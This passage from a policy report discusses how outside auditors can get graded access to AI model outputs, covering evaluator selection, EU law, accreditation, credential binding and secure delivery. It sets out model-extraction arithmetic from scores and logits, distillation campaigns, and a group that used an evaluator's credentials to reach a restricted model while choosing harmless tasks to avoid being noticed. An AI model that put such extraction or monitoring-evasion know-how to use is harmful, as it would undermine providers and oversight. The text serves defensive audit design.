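Choosing evaluators this way also creates conflicts of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work. The work may be useful, but an organisation that serves the provider's researchers and that the provider has considered buying is a poor choice as the only judge of the provider's safety claims.

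The need for future access can influence auditors even when they aren't paid. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, conducted the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redacted nonpublic information, they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted. They initially had two days at OpenAI instead of six, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after pointing out gaps.

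### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator's contacts inside the company can also lose their jobs. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Korbak. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Two of the three linked their dismissal to contact with evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took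 to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denied leaking any.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns. The researchers replied in an open letter, described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, that they had communicated with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. They urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with outside auditors. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's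 recommendations, and METR was among the assessors it announced in November.

The public statements show that the two sides disagree about what employees were free to tell an evaluator, but not which side is right. A provider can reduce the risk of such a dispute by writing down, before the audit, which information its staff may share and who can approve exceptions. Without such a list, cautious employees will say less, and auditors will have more trouble interpreting the outputs they receive.

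### What a regulator can demand

A regulator with legal powers doesn't need the provider to approve of the auditor. The European Union's AI Act gives such powers to different authorities for the two models in the running example.

Credit scoring of individuals is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 74 will give the responsible authority, usually the financial supervisor for a bank, full access to documentation and to the data used for training, validation and testing. The authority can get the source code only if it needs the code to check compliance and tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. Article 74 therefore puts less intrusive access first, but it doesn't rank labels, scores and logits.

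For general-purpose models, such as large language models, Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office carry out its own evaluations, either to judge compliance when the provider's information is not enough or to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can request access through an API or by other technical means, including source code, and this wording is broad enough to cover log-probabilities or full logits. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

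Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission decides whether to evaluate a model and can appoint outside evaluators to do it. The Commission chooses the evaluators, who must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI providers. An outside researcher therefore can't use Article 92 to demand access. A provider can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's courts.

Article 78 requires these authorities and the experts who help them to keep trade secrets confidential, request only data that is strictly necessary, secure it, and delete it when they no longer need it. The "strictly necessary" test is useful for an output tier because an authority that wants to know the probability of the token "Sure" would struggle to justify a request for every logit.

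The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, is weaker. Signatories should have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. Evaluators qualify if they know the risk in question, have experience testing models, follow adequate security procedures and agree to protect confidential information. A provider can go without them if its model is similar in safety to one that has already passed assessment, or if it has searched and found nobody suitable. After release, signatories should also give some outside evaluators free access and publish the criteria for choosing them. The provider still chooses the evaluators, though published criteria make an unfair refusal easier to spot.

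The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model in which a regulator, rather than the provider, decides which researchers qualify. Article 40 covers very large online platforms and search engines. A researcher applies to a national authority called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the coordinator in the country where the platform is established decides. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a reasoned request for data.

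To qualify, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also show that they need the data to study systemic risks in the EU or measures against them, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would create serious security problems or expose confidential information. If it objects, it must propose another way to provide what the researcher needs, and the coordinator decides. The detailed procedure has applied since 29 October 2025.

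Article 40 doesn't give anyone a general right to a language model's logits, but its objection rule would suit an output-tier scheme. A provider that refused to release full logits would have to offer an alternative, such as log-probabilities for 20 fixed tokens, and an official would judge whether that was enough to answer the audit question. Under criteria like Article 40's, the researcher who accused the lender of discrimination could qualify, but the consultancy probably couldn't because it has a commercial interest in credit models.

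Letting regulators decide also has drawbacks. Many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so much of the work under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act falls to one national authority. A publicly funded authority doesn't need to please the provider, but if it has too few specialists, it may be slow or may approve only studies that fit its own priorities.

### Accrediting auditors

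An accreditation body assesses auditors once instead of before every audit. It can examine their competence, finances and security, and withdraw approval if they misbehave. Providers then choose from the auditors the body has approved.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI assurance levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. The paper treats AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. It also calls for a body to oversee the auditors.

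An audit's assurance level and the output tier its auditor receives don't determine each other. A regulator that sees only labels could still be very confident about a gap in approval rates if it selected the cases itself and checked that they went to the real model. A researcher's findings might deserve little confidence, even with full logits, if the provider chose all the prompts. Accreditors should therefore certify that an auditor is fit to handle certain outputs, and whether the auditor needs them should be decided separately for each audit.

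Financial auditing shows how auditors can be overseen. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers, inspects and disciplines the firms that audit listed companies. Fees from listed companies and brokers fund most of the board's work, and firms can appeal its sanctions to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The act also stops auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would make evaluators choose between auditing a provider's models and helping to debug them. Listed companies still pay their own auditors, so the act reduced the conflict of interest but did not remove it.

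Two Californian bills from 2025 took different approaches. An early version of SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injuries or property damage, which gives developers strong reasons both to take part and to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 focused on the auditors, proposing a public register in which they would enrol and a way for people to report misconduct. A register helps a provider confirm an auditor's identity and lets the public see complaints, but being listed doesn't prove that an auditor can run a sound test or protect a file of logits.

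Accreditation takes time and money, which large firms can spare more easily than university groups. If only accredited auditors could receive scores, a large firm might have them long before a university group did.

### A committee and the precedent from genetics

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has already had to decide who should receive detailed statistics that can expose individuals. Genetic studies compare people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome. NIH used to publish summary results from these studies, including how common each genetic variant was among participants, but kept individual records under stricter control.

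In 2008, Homer and colleagues showed that such summaries could reveal whether a particular person had taken part. Like membership inference on an AI model, the method requires the attacker to have the person's record already. At each position $j$, let $Y_j$ be the share of the person's two gene copies that carry the variant, which is 0, 0.5 or 1. Let $P_j$ be the variant's frequency in the general population and $M_j$ its frequency in the study. The attacker calculates

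$$D_j = |Y_j - P_j| - |Y_j - M_j|$$

which is positive when the person is closer to the study than to the population. If the person's value is 0.5, the population's is 0.300 and the study's is 0.302, then $D_j$ is 0.002.

One position proves nothing. In a study of 1,000 people, with variants that have a frequency of about 30%, $D_j$ averages about 0.0003 for a participant and zero for anyone else, and it typically varies by 0.01 from one position to the next. But over 500,000 independent positions, the standard error of the average falls to

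$$\frac{0.01}{\sqrt{500{,}000}} \approx 0.000014$$

so a participant's average is about 20 standard errors above zero. Real positions are partly correlated and the attacker's population figures are imperfect, which weakens the evidence. Even so, a summary that looked harmless at every single position was revealing as a whole.

NIH responded in 2008 by moving the summaries to controlled access. Researchers had to apply to a data access committee, which checked whether the proposed use matched the participants' consent. Applicants needed a senior research post and the signature of an official at their institution, who shared responsibility for the data.

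In 2018, NIH reopened most of the summaries to everyone because it had concluded that the benefits of wide use outweighed the privacy risk, which it now considered low for most studies. Institutions could still mark a study as sensitive, for example because it involved a small, isolated population or a stigmatised condition, and access to the summaries from those studies stayed restricted.

The precedent closely matches output tiers because NIH changed the conditions for one kind of output and kept individual records restricted throughout. NIH restricted that output soon after an attack was demonstrated, but took ten years to reopen general access. A committee for AI outputs should therefore set a date for reviewing each restriction, and ask whether an attack that works in principle does serious harm in practice.

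NIH's committees consist of government staff, so they are independent of the scientists who ran a study but not of NIH. NIH also funds research and wants people to use the results, whereas an AI provider may lose business if someone copies its model. A committee can't overcome a provider's reluctance unless a contract or a law requires the provider to follow the committee's decisions.

For the lender, such a committee might include a statistician, a security specialist, a lawyer and someone who represents borrowers. It would assess the researcher's plan without considering whether the lender would like the result. If each provider paid a fixed annual fee, the committee's income would not depend on its decisions.

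| Who decides | Main criteria | If an auditor disagrees | Who pays | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Expertise, security and an established relationship | Complain publicly, or challenge redactions if the agreement allows it | The provider supplies access and equipment, and sometimes a fee | It picks agreeable auditors or narrows their questions |
| Regulator | Legal purpose, necessity and independence | Administrative review or the courts, where the law gives the auditor a right to apply | Mostly the public | It lacks staff, or ignores questions outside its priorities |
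| Accreditation body | Competence, security and professional conduct | An appeals panel or a supervising agency | Auditors or the industry, through fees | Auditors still depend on the providers that hire them, and small groups can't afford to qualify |
| Access committee | The merit of the audit plan and the least revealing output that would answer it | A second panel with different members | A public fund or a fixed levy on providers | It becomes slow and overcautious, or the provider ignores it |

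### How many auditors to admit

A provider that admits more organisations gives outputs to more people who might leak them. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of a leak in a year, independently of the others. With $n$ organisations, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

which is 4.9% for five, 9.6% for ten and 39.5% for fifty. AI companies have this kind of worry. Reuters reported that they feared embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

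More auditors also find more faults. If each has a 20% chance of finding a particular fault, again independently, five auditors have a 67% chance of finding it between them. Ten have an 89% chance, and fifty are almost certain to find it. On these invented figures, going from five auditors to ten adds 22 percentage points to the chance of finding the fault and about 5 to the chance of a leak. Going from ten to fifty adds 11 points to the chance of finding the fault and 30 to the chance of a leak.

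The calculation favours a moderate number of auditors only if they work independently. If the provider selects ten evaluators who all run the tests it suggested and want to be invited back, they may find little more than one would. Replacing two of them with critics could improve the audit more than adding ten similar firms. This is the best reason for someone other than the provider to choose at least some of the auditors. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter asking for broad access, protection from retaliation and independent control of findings.

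A single small team can also miss a lot. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Another contributor to the same article called METR's access the best news of the week. Both work for security firms and were commenting on an announcement, so neither view is evidence about how the audit will turn out. Krell's point about workload is still reasonable, but it applies less to a narrow audit of outputs, since two people could easily analyse 7,100 scores from the credit model.

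The damage from a leak depends on what the output reveals and how many people have it. Fifty groups could safely receive rounded log-probabilities for the same 20 tokens, since pooling their replies would still not reveal the hidden dimension. Full logits should go to far fewer groups. A provider can therefore make many auditors eligible for the less revealing outputs and only a few eligible for the rest, instead of setting one entry standard for everyone.

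The number of people with access within each organisation matters too. METR (2026) lets only the researchers on an evaluation generate or see a model's replies, and gives each unreleased model an animal codename that staff use in all internal discussion. Whoever screens auditors should ask about precautions like these before considering how well known an organisation is.

An auditor with ties to the provider may be too lenient, and one with ties to a rival has a reason to copy the model or exaggerate its faults. Applicants should therefore disclose payments, shareholdings, job offers, acquisition talks and lawsuits involving the provider or its rivals. A ban on working for two companies at once would reduce leaks between them, but it could deprive a provider of its most experienced auditors. METR, for example, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Using a separate team and separate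 records for each company would preserve more of that experience.

Public criticism of the provider does not create this kind of conflict. The researcher who accused the lender of discrimination should disclose the article and commit to a method of analysis before seeing any scores, so that nobody can later choose a method to suit a conclusion. The banking supervisor can rely on its legal powers. The consultancy could use the scores to build a competing product, so it should not receive them while it works for the lender's rivals. It could still help design tests for another auditor to run.

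## Authenticating auditors and delivering the outputs

Suppose the access committee approves the university researcher who accused the lender of discrimination. She may send the credit model 7,100 queries and receive a score with two decimal places for each. The lender has to make sure that only she gets the scores, and only while her approval lasts.

### Proving who the researcher is

An impostor could write to the lender in the researcher's name, attach a copy of her university card and ask for a login. Identity proofing is the process of ruling this out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides it into three steps. The service identifies the real person the application refers to, checks that the documents are genuine, and then checks that they belong to the applicant. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define three identity assurance levels (IALs),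 each adding to the requirements of the one before.

| Level | What the service does | What the level is designed to limit |
|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | Checks name and other core details against reliable records, remotely or in person | Automated mass enrolment and invented identities |
| IAL2 | Collects more evidence and checks more strictly that it belongs to the applicant, remotely or in person | Targeted attacks, stolen documents and simple forgeries |
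| IAL3 | Has a trained agent meet the applicant on site, and records at least one biometric, such as a fingerprint | Sophisticated forgery and deception |

IAL2 would be a reasonable choice for the credit model, since a researcher abroad can complete it without travelling. A provider that releases full logits could require IAL3. At the end of IAL3's on-site session, the applicant receives a login device tied to her account, so nobody can intercept it in the post.

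Even IAL3 establishes only a person's identity. The guidelines apply to individuals, not organisations, and do not specify what each person is entitled to. The lender still needs evidence that the researcher works at the university and that the committee approved her audit.

### Carrying proof of role and permission

Genomic databases face the same problem, because a researcher may need data from several repositories and each has to confirm her employer and her approvals. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH) publishes a standard for this called the Passport. A Passport is a collection of short, digitally signed statements called visas. According to *A report on GA4GH researcher ID*, the researcher's university signs the visa for her status, and a data access committee signs the visa for her permission to use a dataset. When she logs in, a broker collects her visas and presents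 them to the repository, which checks them and decides whether to let her in.

NIH, whose committees control access to sensitive genetic data, has its own type of visa. The visa combines permissions for several datasets in dbGaP, NIH's database of genetic studies. GA4GH's registry has listed it since 2020.

One visa can depend on another. In one example from the GA4GH specification, a committee grants access to a dataset on condition that the user is on the faculty of Stanford's medical school. The repository must ignore the grant unless the Passport also contains a valid visa for that role. The lender's committee could attach the same kind of condition to the researcher's approval. If she left the university, her approval would lapse when her role visa expired, even if nobody told the lender.

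Each visa also shows who vouched for the claim in it. A user can vouch for herself, as when she accepts terms of use, and an official with power to bind the university can vouch for her role. The lender should accept only the official or the university's own records as proof of employment. Even then, GA4GH warns that universities differ in whether they use "faculty" for people who do research, teach or work with students. A role visa is therefore weak evidence that someone can run a sound audit.

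A recent signature can also hide an old check. The visas in GA4GH's main example last about two weeks, but the organisations behind them confirmed the facts almost a year before the issuers signed. GA4GH therefore lets a repository limit the age of the confirmation as well as the life of the visa:

$$\text{now} + \text{time requested} < \min(\text{expiry},\ \text{date confirmed} + \text{maximum age})$$

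Suppose the researcher's role visa expires in 90 days, but the university confirmed her role 300 days ago and the lender only accepts confirmations up to 365 days old. She has 65 days left, so a 60-day audit can go ahead, but a 70-day audit has to wait until the university confirms her role again.

An AI scheme could add a visa for an output tier, such as credit-model scores to two decimal places. A researcher could then use a passport to show the same proof of employment to several lenders, but each lender would still decide which universities, committees and brokers to trust, and whether to grant access.

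### Verified customers of AI companies

AI companies have also tied output detail to a customer's status. OpenAI introduced organisation verification for its API in 2025. In the developer-forum thread *To verify an organization account appears to be as good as impossible*, a poster who appears to speak for the company lists reasoning summaries among the features that required verification. These summaries describe how a model reasoned before answering, so verified customers could receive more detail than unverified ones from the same model.

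It is unclear whether this restriction still applies. According to OpenAI's help page *API Organization Verification*, verification may be necessary for "certain products, features, models, or programs", but the page doesn't mention reasoning summaries. It describes business verification, which uses official company records, and identity verification, which uses a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie. OpenAI doesn't accept student cards or company badges. When the scheme was new, Singh (2025) reported that one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. Now each person can verify only one account or organisation, which could be awkward for a researcher who works with two organisations.

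Approval for one product doesn't necessarily carry over to another. OpenAI gives no further details about individual decisions and doesn't override them manually, although some applicants can retry or appeal. An auditor who is refused access would need reasons and an independent review, though a customer who wants a new feature may manage without them.

Anthropic had a less formal arrangement in 2025. Its API returned summaries of its Claude 4 models' reasoning, and the company told developers who needed the full text to contact its sales team. Neither arrangement was designed for audits, where the provider also has to consider why the auditor wants the replies and how the auditor will protect them.

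### Tying a credential to one device

Once the lender has checked the researcher's identity and role, it has to give her software a way to log in. This is usually an API key, a long string of characters that the software sends with every query. Anyone who has the key can use it, so if the researcher emails a colleague an analysis script that contains the key, the colleague can use the auditor tier too.

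Many services use temporary access tokens instead of permanent keys, under a standard called OAuth. Anyone who has a copy of an ordinary token can use it until it expires. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), a technical standard by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, defines a stronger kind of token.

Mutual TLS (Transport Layer Security) relies on pairs of linked keys. The researcher's computer signs messages with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. A certificate is a file that contains the public key and identifies its owner. On an ordinary secure connection, only the server has to prove that it holds the private key for its certificate. Mutual TLS requires the researcher's computer to do so as well.

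When the auditor requests a token, the lender's login server stores a fingerprint of her certificate in it. For each query, the model server compares that fingerprint with the certificate on the current connection. If they differ, the server must reject the query, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023, RFC 9449) applies the same idea to individual requests. The researcher's software attaches a newly signed proof to every query, containing the time, a unique number, the address of the request and a fingerprint of the token. DPoP suits browser applications, where certificates are awkward for users. Mutual TLS is a natural choice for analysis scripts on a university server.

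Neither standard ties a token to a device unless the private key stays on that device. If the key is an ordinary file, a thief can copy it along with the token. The researcher should therefore keep it in a security chip or hardware key that signs messages without releasing the private key. Malicious software on her computer could still use the chip to sign queries while she is logged in. It could also prepare proofs with future timestamps and send them elsewhere for later use. The lender can prevent the use of proofs prepared in advance by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value from its server.

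A DPoP proof also doesn't cover the contents of a query, so the lender's server should look up the researcher's tier in its own records and ignore any tier named in the query.

### Following one query

The researcher now wants to know what would happen to an applicant with a score of 0.70 if they had missed one more payment. Her software sends the altered application, and the lender's server runs these checks.

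| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the token genuine and still valid? | The lender issued it at 10:00, and it lasts until 11:00 |
| Does the sender hold the right private key? | The certificate matches the fingerprint in the token |
| Is the audit still approved? | The committee's approval and the researcher's role visa are both valid |
| Is the input within the agreed scope? | It changes one feature of one of the 100 applications chosen for robustness tests |
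| Is any of the query budget left? | She has used 6,212 of 7,100 queries |
| Which output tier applies? | Label and score with two decimals |

The model calculates a probability of 0.6341, and the server returns "approve, 0.63". If a check fails, the server should return an error rather than the label alone. Otherwise the researcher could receive scores for some cases and only labels for others, with no explanation for the difference.

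The server should count queries over the whole audit, because otherwise each new hourly token would reset the query budget. For a language model, the server should count positions in the text instead of queries. These checks keep the researcher within her agreement, but they don't prevent her from copying the credit model.

The server then logs who sent the query, when, for which audit, and what results it sent back. A Passport can't replace this log, since GA4GH designed visas for deciding who gets access, not for recording what people do with it. Both sides can use the log if they later disagree about a result, but it also lets the lender see what the auditor is investigating. If she changes applicants' postcodes hundreds of times, the lender can guess what her report will be about and prepare a defence, or quietly change the model. The agreement could let the lender's security staff read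 the log but keep it from the credit team until she publishes.

### Ending access

Suppose the researcher leaves the university at 10:05 and the lender cancels her approval immediately. If the model server checks only the token's signature and expiry time, she can keep sending queries until 11:00. If it checks the token with the login server on every query, it rejects her next one, but each query then requires an extra lookup. The lookup is worthwhile for the credit model because copying it takes only 21 queries, which someone can send in seconds.

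Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, treat stolen credentials and access that outlasts an audit as risks at every level of access. They recommend hardware keys, credentials that expire automatically, a checklist for closing accounts and searches for dormant ones. They also propose assessing an evaluator's security before granting access. Their study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, which Google supported, draws on three workshops and input from 39 experts. It doesn't cover access by regulators.

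An auditor whose account is closed still has the replies she saved. Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require the auditor to destroy data and forbid her to log outputs in a way that would allow distillation. But she needs to keep enough evidence to defend her findings. The two parties could leave the raw scores with an independent archive that releases them only to someone reviewing a disputed result.

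### Choosing where the auditor works

For querying a model, Hurel and colleagues also rate the risk of bypassing its safety measures as high and the risk of model theft as medium. But they put all outputs, from final answers to logits, in one category, so the ratings can't help a provider choose between output tiers. They also place logits at the grey-box level, AL2, while Charnock and colleagues reserve full logits for AL3. An access agreement should therefore name the exact outputs instead of relying on a level's label.

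A remote API is the easiest arrangement for the auditor. She can use her own tools, follow up surprising results immediately and keep the replies. The provider can limit what it sends but can't control what happens to the data afterwards. This is acceptable for log-probabilities of 20 fixed tokens, which reveal little about a language model even if they leak. Full logits for 2,500 prompts and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens are riskier, because those 250 million numbers are more than enough to recover the last layer of a model with a hidden dimension of 2,048.

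For outputs like these, the provider can have the auditor use a supervised workstation that blocks internet access, external drives and copying. She can examine the logits freely but can't remove 250 million of them. She could still remember that the hidden dimension is 2,048, or write down the credit model's 21 numbers. She also has to travel, learn unfamiliar software and work where the provider may be watching.

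On-site work doesn't guarantee good access either. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack couldn't query the main model even at OpenAI's offices. METR's arrangement at Anthropic allows much broader work but is much harder to offer to dozens of small research groups.

The third arrangement is close to one that Shevlane sketched in 2022. The auditor submits a program, and the provider runs it on the model in a secure environment and releases only checked results. For example, the program could read all 250 million logits and return the average probability of 500 harmful opening words, without the auditor seeing the logits themselves.

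The provider has to check the auditor's program as well as the size of its results, because a dishonest auditor could disguise a secret as a finding. A reported error rate of 20.48% could encode a hidden dimension of 2,048, and a table of 21 group averages could contain the whole credit model. Having auditors submit code protects large secrets far better than small ones. The last layer of the language model, for example, would be much harder to extract this way because it consists of about 205 million numbers.

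With this protection, the auditor can't look at individual outputs to find out why a result is odd, and every change to her program needs another review. If each review takes a day, reviewing 15 versions takes up three-quarters of the Code of Practice's 20 business days. She can reduce the number of reviews by first testing the program on an open-weight model with the same kind of outputs.

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, can make the arrangement less one-sided. It is a protected part of a computer whose memory is meant to be unreadable even to the machine's operator. The auditor can send encrypted test questions that only the enclave can decrypt, so the provider can't read them or prepare the model for them. The provider still has to see the program, or trust a third party to check it.

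Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves and environments that block data exports, mainly to prevent theft of a model's weights and accidental exposure. They base this on expert judgement and report no trials of enclaves in audits, so their work doesn't show how much an enclave would slow an auditor down. They also rate stolen credentials and lingering access as high risks when outsiders can access the provider's computing infrastructure, compared with medium when outsiders query a model. Programs that auditors submit should therefore run on machines isolated from the provider's other systems.

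| Delivery | What it prevents | What can still get out | Cost to the auditor | Suitable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote API with bound credentials | Use of a stolen token without its private key, and queries beyond the agreed scope or budget | Every reply the auditor receives | Low: she works with her own tools | Scores, and log-probabilities of fixed tokens |
| Supervised workstation | Bulk copying of outputs | Anything she can remember or write down | Travel, unfamiliar equipment and less privacy | Full logits that she needs to explore |
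| Submitted code, with or without an enclave | Direct access to the raw outputs | Small secrets disguised as results | Slow revisions, and no view of individual cases | Full logits or gradients, when she can define the calculation in advance |

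## What an insider or a stolen credential can take

The controls on an auditor's login determine who can send queries, but they don't change what the replies contain. Anyone who obtains the replies can try the extraction attacks that the public tier makes harder. An auditor tier therefore reopens the extraction channel at least partly, and for the credit model it does so completely. For the language model, full logits expose the last layer, while log-probabilities for 20 fixed tokens reveal very little.

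A thief could get the outputs by stealing a credential or an honest auditor's files, and a dishonest auditor or an employee of the provider could leak them. Different controls work against each of these threats.

### What 10,000 queries can buy

Suppose each auditor may send 10,000 queries. Copying the credit model takes 21 queries with exact scores, so that limit allows 476 copies. Even with labels alone, it allows 25.

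If the language model has a hidden dimension of 4,096 and each query returns one full list of logits, less than half the query budget is enough to expose the last layer. If the provider returns a list for every token of a 500-token reply, nine queries are enough.

A budget limits distillation much more, because distillation takes large amounts of text. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. In September, Anthropic attributed a larger campaign to Alibaba, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The table compares these campaigns with one auditor's budget.

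| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Equivalent number of 10,000-query budgets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 15 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 340 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 1,300 |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | 15,100 |

At its peak, the campaign attributed to Alibaba sent nearly 3 million queries a day. At that rate, 10,000 queries take about five minutes.

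The counts and attributions are Anthropic's own. The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). China has publicly rejected such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

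The volumes also don't show how many exchanges it takes to make a useful copy. Someone who wants to copy one narrow skill might need far fewer than MiniMax allegedly collected. A reply with full probabilities would be more useful for copying than a text reply, but it would have to be worth 15 text replies for one auditor's budget to match the campaign attributed to DeepSeek.

A limit on each account works only if accounts are hard to get. The February campaigns used about 24,000 accounts for 16 million exchanges, an average of roughly 670 per account, which is far below 10,000. Anthropic says that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those it lost. A provider that knows each of its 50 auditors can enforce a limit much more easily. But Anthropic also says that people most often set up fraudulent accounts through security research programmes, educational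 accounts and startup accounts, and an auditor tier will attract the same impostors.

Anthropic reported that terms of service and account bans didn't stop people from collecting text on a large scale. It didn't describe anyone taking log-probabilities, or a vetted auditor taking part.

### A stolen credential

A thief can sometimes get a credential without breaking into anything. In July 2025, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency uploaded a script to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The script contained a private API key for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reported that the key gave access to at least 52 language models, including one that xAI had created four days before the upload. The employee removed the script after a security consultant warned him, but the key still worked when the article appeared.

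The case shows how much one careless upload can expose, and that removing a key from public view doesn't revoke it. A credential bound to a security chip would have been useless to someone who found only the script. There is no report that anyone used the key to extract a model, and the article doesn't mention whether the models returned probabilities. The employee wasn't an auditor, so the case isn't evidence of how carefully auditors behave.

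How much a thief can take depends on how fast the provider answers queries and how soon it revokes the credential. If the provider spreads the 10,000 queries over 20 business days, a thief with one day's access to the language model gets 500 full lists of logits, far too few to find a hidden dimension of 4,096. A thief with access to the credit model has what they need after the first 21 queries.

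This protection also assumes that the thief starts with no lists. If the auditor's computer already holds 3,600 lists, a thief who takes both the files and the credential can collect the rest in about a day.

### A dishonest auditor

A dishonest auditor has a valid login, an approved device and a legitimate reason to send unusual queries. To test the credit model's robustness, she changes one feature at a time, as someone copying the model would. If she receives full logits from the language model, she can copy it using ordinary, varied prompts. The provider could therefore inspect every query without finding anything wrong.

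The clearest reported case of someone misusing evaluation access involves Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because it was good at finding software vulnerabilities. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported in April that a few members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly used that person's credentials and found the model with help from details in a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. They avoided offensive cybersecurity tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them.

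Most of this comes from one unnamed person, who supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It had found no breach of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a California Cybersecurity Integration Center bulletin from 28 April, cites press reports that three people were involved and says Anthropic had since revoked the access.

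If the reports are right, an evaluator's credentials gave access to a model outside the evaluator's assignment. A provider can prevent this by checking every query against a list of the models the agreement covers. Monitoring that looks for dangerous prompts can miss a group like this one, which chose harmless tasks. But nobody has reported that the group copied Mythos, obtained its weights or received richer outputs than an authorised user would.

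An auditor can also obtain replies within her permissions and pass them on afterwards, much as Aleksandr Kogan did with Facebook data in the Cambridge Analytica affair. Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, ran a personality-quiz app on Facebook that he presented as academic research. About 270,000 people installed it. Facebook's rules at the time also let apps collect data about users' friends, and the company later estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

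Facebook learned of the transfer in 2015, removed the app and obtained written assurances that the recipients had destroyed the data. In March 2018, it said it had received reports that some of the data still existed. Facebook had authorised the app to collect the data, so no stolen password was involved. But Facebook gave many app developers similar access and hadn't vetted Kogan the way a provider would vet an auditor, so the affair is stronger evidence against relying on deletion promises than against vetting.

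Outsiders can also buy the replies a model gives to authorised users. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign actors have bought logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. The provider sees only an ordinary customer because the sale takes place elsewhere.

### Files stolen from an honest auditor

Someone who steals an auditor's saved replies can't choose new queries, but usually doesn't need to. Suppose the thief gets 10,000 applications and their credit scores, rounded to two decimals. Rounding typically changes a score by about 0.003. Near the applicant's score of 0.70, this corresponds to an error of about 0.014 in the logit. The errors largely cancel when the thief fits the model's weights to all the applications together. If missed payments vary by about one between applicants and aren't correlated with the other features, the standard error of their weight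 is roughly

$$\frac{0.014}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 0.00014$$

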